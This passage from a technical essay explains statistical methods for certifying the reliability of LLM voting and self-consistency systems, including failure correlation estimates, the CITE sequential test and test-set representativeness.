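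Two or more samples fail together on 60 inputs, whereas independence predicts 13.4. Different models in a panel have different failure rates, so the tester can compare them in pairs. If two models fail on Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T inputs, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* gives the expected number of shared failures as FᵢFⱼ/T. Two models that fail on 50 and 40 of 2,000 inputs should share one failure by chance, so fifteen would be strong evidence of dependence. The formula treats all inputs as equally hard, which is why the paper analyzes ordinary inputs and edge cases separately.

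The log also provides an estimate of the error correlation ρ. There are ten pairs of samples per input, or 20,000 pairs in all, and both samples are wrong in 296 of them (1.48%). Subtracting the 0.07% expected under independence and dividing by 0.0266 × 0.9734 gives ρ = 0.54. Bay and Yearick use an estimator based on variances,

ρ = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W),

where n is the number of samples per input, B measures how much the failure rate varies between inputs, and W measures how much the samples for the same input differ. In this log, B is 0.0823 and W is 0.0118, which gives the same result.

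Bay and Yearick estimate the uncertainty in ρ by resampling problems from the log with replacement and recalculating ρ each time. They resample whole problems because answers to the same problem may be correlated. For Llama-3-70B on GSM8K, their 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.54 despite 10,000 samples per problem, because the model seldom fails. When failures are very rare, the estimate can be negative. Bay and Yearick advise replacing a negative estimate with zero, but that zero is not evidence of independence.

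All five samples are wrong on 18 inputs, an all-wrong rate of 0.9%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for this rate runs from 0.5% to 1.4%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, 18 or more all-wrong inputs would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, 18 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Chen suggests using the lower limit to decide whether a better selection method is worth building. At that limit, a method that picks one of the five answers can be right at most about 99.5% of the time, which is at most about two percentage points better than a single sample. For the 40 failed votes, the interval is 1.4% to 2.7%, and this is the one to use in a reliability claim.

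Recording individual failures as well as system failures can make an assessor either more or less confident in the system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculated this effect for a two-channel system that fails only if both channels do. In their example, the assessor already knows that the channels fail on 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 inputs. After 10,000 tests without a joint failure, the assessor can be 99% sure that the system's failure rate is below 0.041%. If the assessor also takes into account that one channel failed alone ten times and the other five times, the limit drops to 0.0245%.

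Littlewood and colleagues interpret the absence of joint failures as a sign of negative correlation, because by their account independence predicts 2.5 of them. But if one channel fails ten times in 10,000 tests and the other fails five times, independence predicts only 0.005 joint failures. The figure of 2.5 matches the assessor's initial belief that about half of the second channel's failures would be shared. The data on separate failures therefore improved the result by correcting a pessimistic assumption, and gave almost no evidence about whether the channels were better than independent. With another common choice of initial belief, these data do not change the result.

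### A certificate for the most common answer

All of these measurements require correct answers for comparison. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of the same name for self-consistency. The test does not require correct answers, but it certifies only that a particular answer is the one the model gives most often to a particular question.

The user chooses a target answer and an acceptable probability of error, ε, then draws samples one at a time. CITE compares the target with the runner-up by means of an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes a fraction λ of the money on each draw. The money grows by a factor of 1 + λ if the target appears, shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ if the runner-up appears, and otherwise stays the same. After a samples of the target and b of the runner-up, the gambler has

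(1 + λ)ᵃ(1 − λ)ᵇ.

If the target is no more likely than a given rival, betting against that rival makes no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching 3/ε dollars is at most ε/3. For ε = 5%, the gambler must reach $60. With λ = 0.5, 20 votes for the target and 5 for the rival give $104, which is enough, but 20 and 6 give only $52. CITE averages the result over several values of λ because the best value depends on unknown probabilities.

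An answer that has not yet appeared could still be more likely than the target, so CITE also calculates a lower limit on the target's probability and an upper limit on the probability of any unseen answer. After t samples, the upper limit is the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u is at most ε/3. With ε = 5%, this limit is about 20% after 25 samples and 7% after 100. CITE stops when the gambler has enough money and the target's lower limit exceeds the upper limit for unseen answers. The bet and the two limits each have an error probability of at most ε/3, so CITE certifies a wrong target with probability at most ε, however long the user keeps sampling.

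This guarantee requires independent draws and a target chosen without looking at the samples used in the test. If the user picks whichever answer is leading in those samples, the guarantee no longer applies. The user can instead choose the target from a first batch of samples and test it on a second.

Ota and colleagues checked the error rate by choosing the second most common answer as the target. CITE and the methods they compared it with certified that answer at most 5.2% of the time on any problem, close to the intended limit of 5%. With Qwen3-30B on a set of emergency-room cases, CITE certified the most common answer at least 98% of the time, after about twelve samples on average. Questions with more scattered answers need many more samples. On one set of science problems, GPT-OSS-20B gave about 250 different answers per problem.

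A certified answer can still be wrong. If the model's most common answer is wrong on 2% of questions, CITE will eventually certify a wrong answer on nearly all of that 2%. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) calls this a "stable hallucination". *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive correlation between agreement among samples and the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve cases it studied, but the correlation was never above 0.6. For the same reason, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that self-consistency needs labeled examples. A hospital could use CITE to establish that a model consistently gives a patient the same urgency score, but it would need cases with known correct scores to find out how often the model's scores are right.

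### Test inputs that differ from real use

A test set that includes every kind of input can still mislead if its proportions don't match real use. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of input, which supports a failure rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. Only six of those tests (0.2%) come from one of the classes. If that class makes up 10.2% of real use, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 4.0%.

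This is because six successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 39% within the class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%. A voting system could easily have such a weakness. Byerly and Khashabi found that models often missed evidence in certain positions in a long document, so a serious problem could go undetected if the test set has few long documents.

When the real proportions of the classes are uncertain, extra tests of the rare ones are a precaution that takes little work. In the same example, 300 more tests of the rare class lower the limit from 4.0% to 0.22%. Adding 300 tests to every class keeps the limit at 0.1% even if the share of any class rises by ten percentage points.

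### Changes that call for a new test

Bishop and Povyakalo note that after a failure, engineers have to correct a reactor protection system and test it again from the beginning. The same rule makes sense for a voting system, because a new prompt that fixes one answer may change thousands of others. Developers cannot avoid the new test by extrapolating from past improvements. Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating for a program whose failure rate fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the reliability required for aircraft after 23 corrections, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

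A new model version needs a new test even if its average accuracy is higher, because its persistent errors may be on different inputs. A new temperature setting also needs one. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' experiment, changing the temperature changed 6.6% of GPT-OSS-20B's winning answers, which is far too many to ignore if the target is one failure in 1,000.

If the log contains enough samples for each input, a developer can change the number of samples or the voting rule and recalculate the votes without new model calls. But if the same results are used to choose the best of several configurations and to test it, the winner will look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 configurations that each fail 1% of the time, using a fresh set of 299 inputs for each. Each configuration has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The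 developer should therefore choose the configuration on one set of inputs and test it on a new set.

The system may also need more testing when its users' inputs change, even if the developer has changed nothing. If users begin to send more inputs from a class that was rare in the test, the developer can recalculate the limit with the new proportions and test more inputs from that class. Results from the other classes remain valid as long as the inputs within those classes have not changed.
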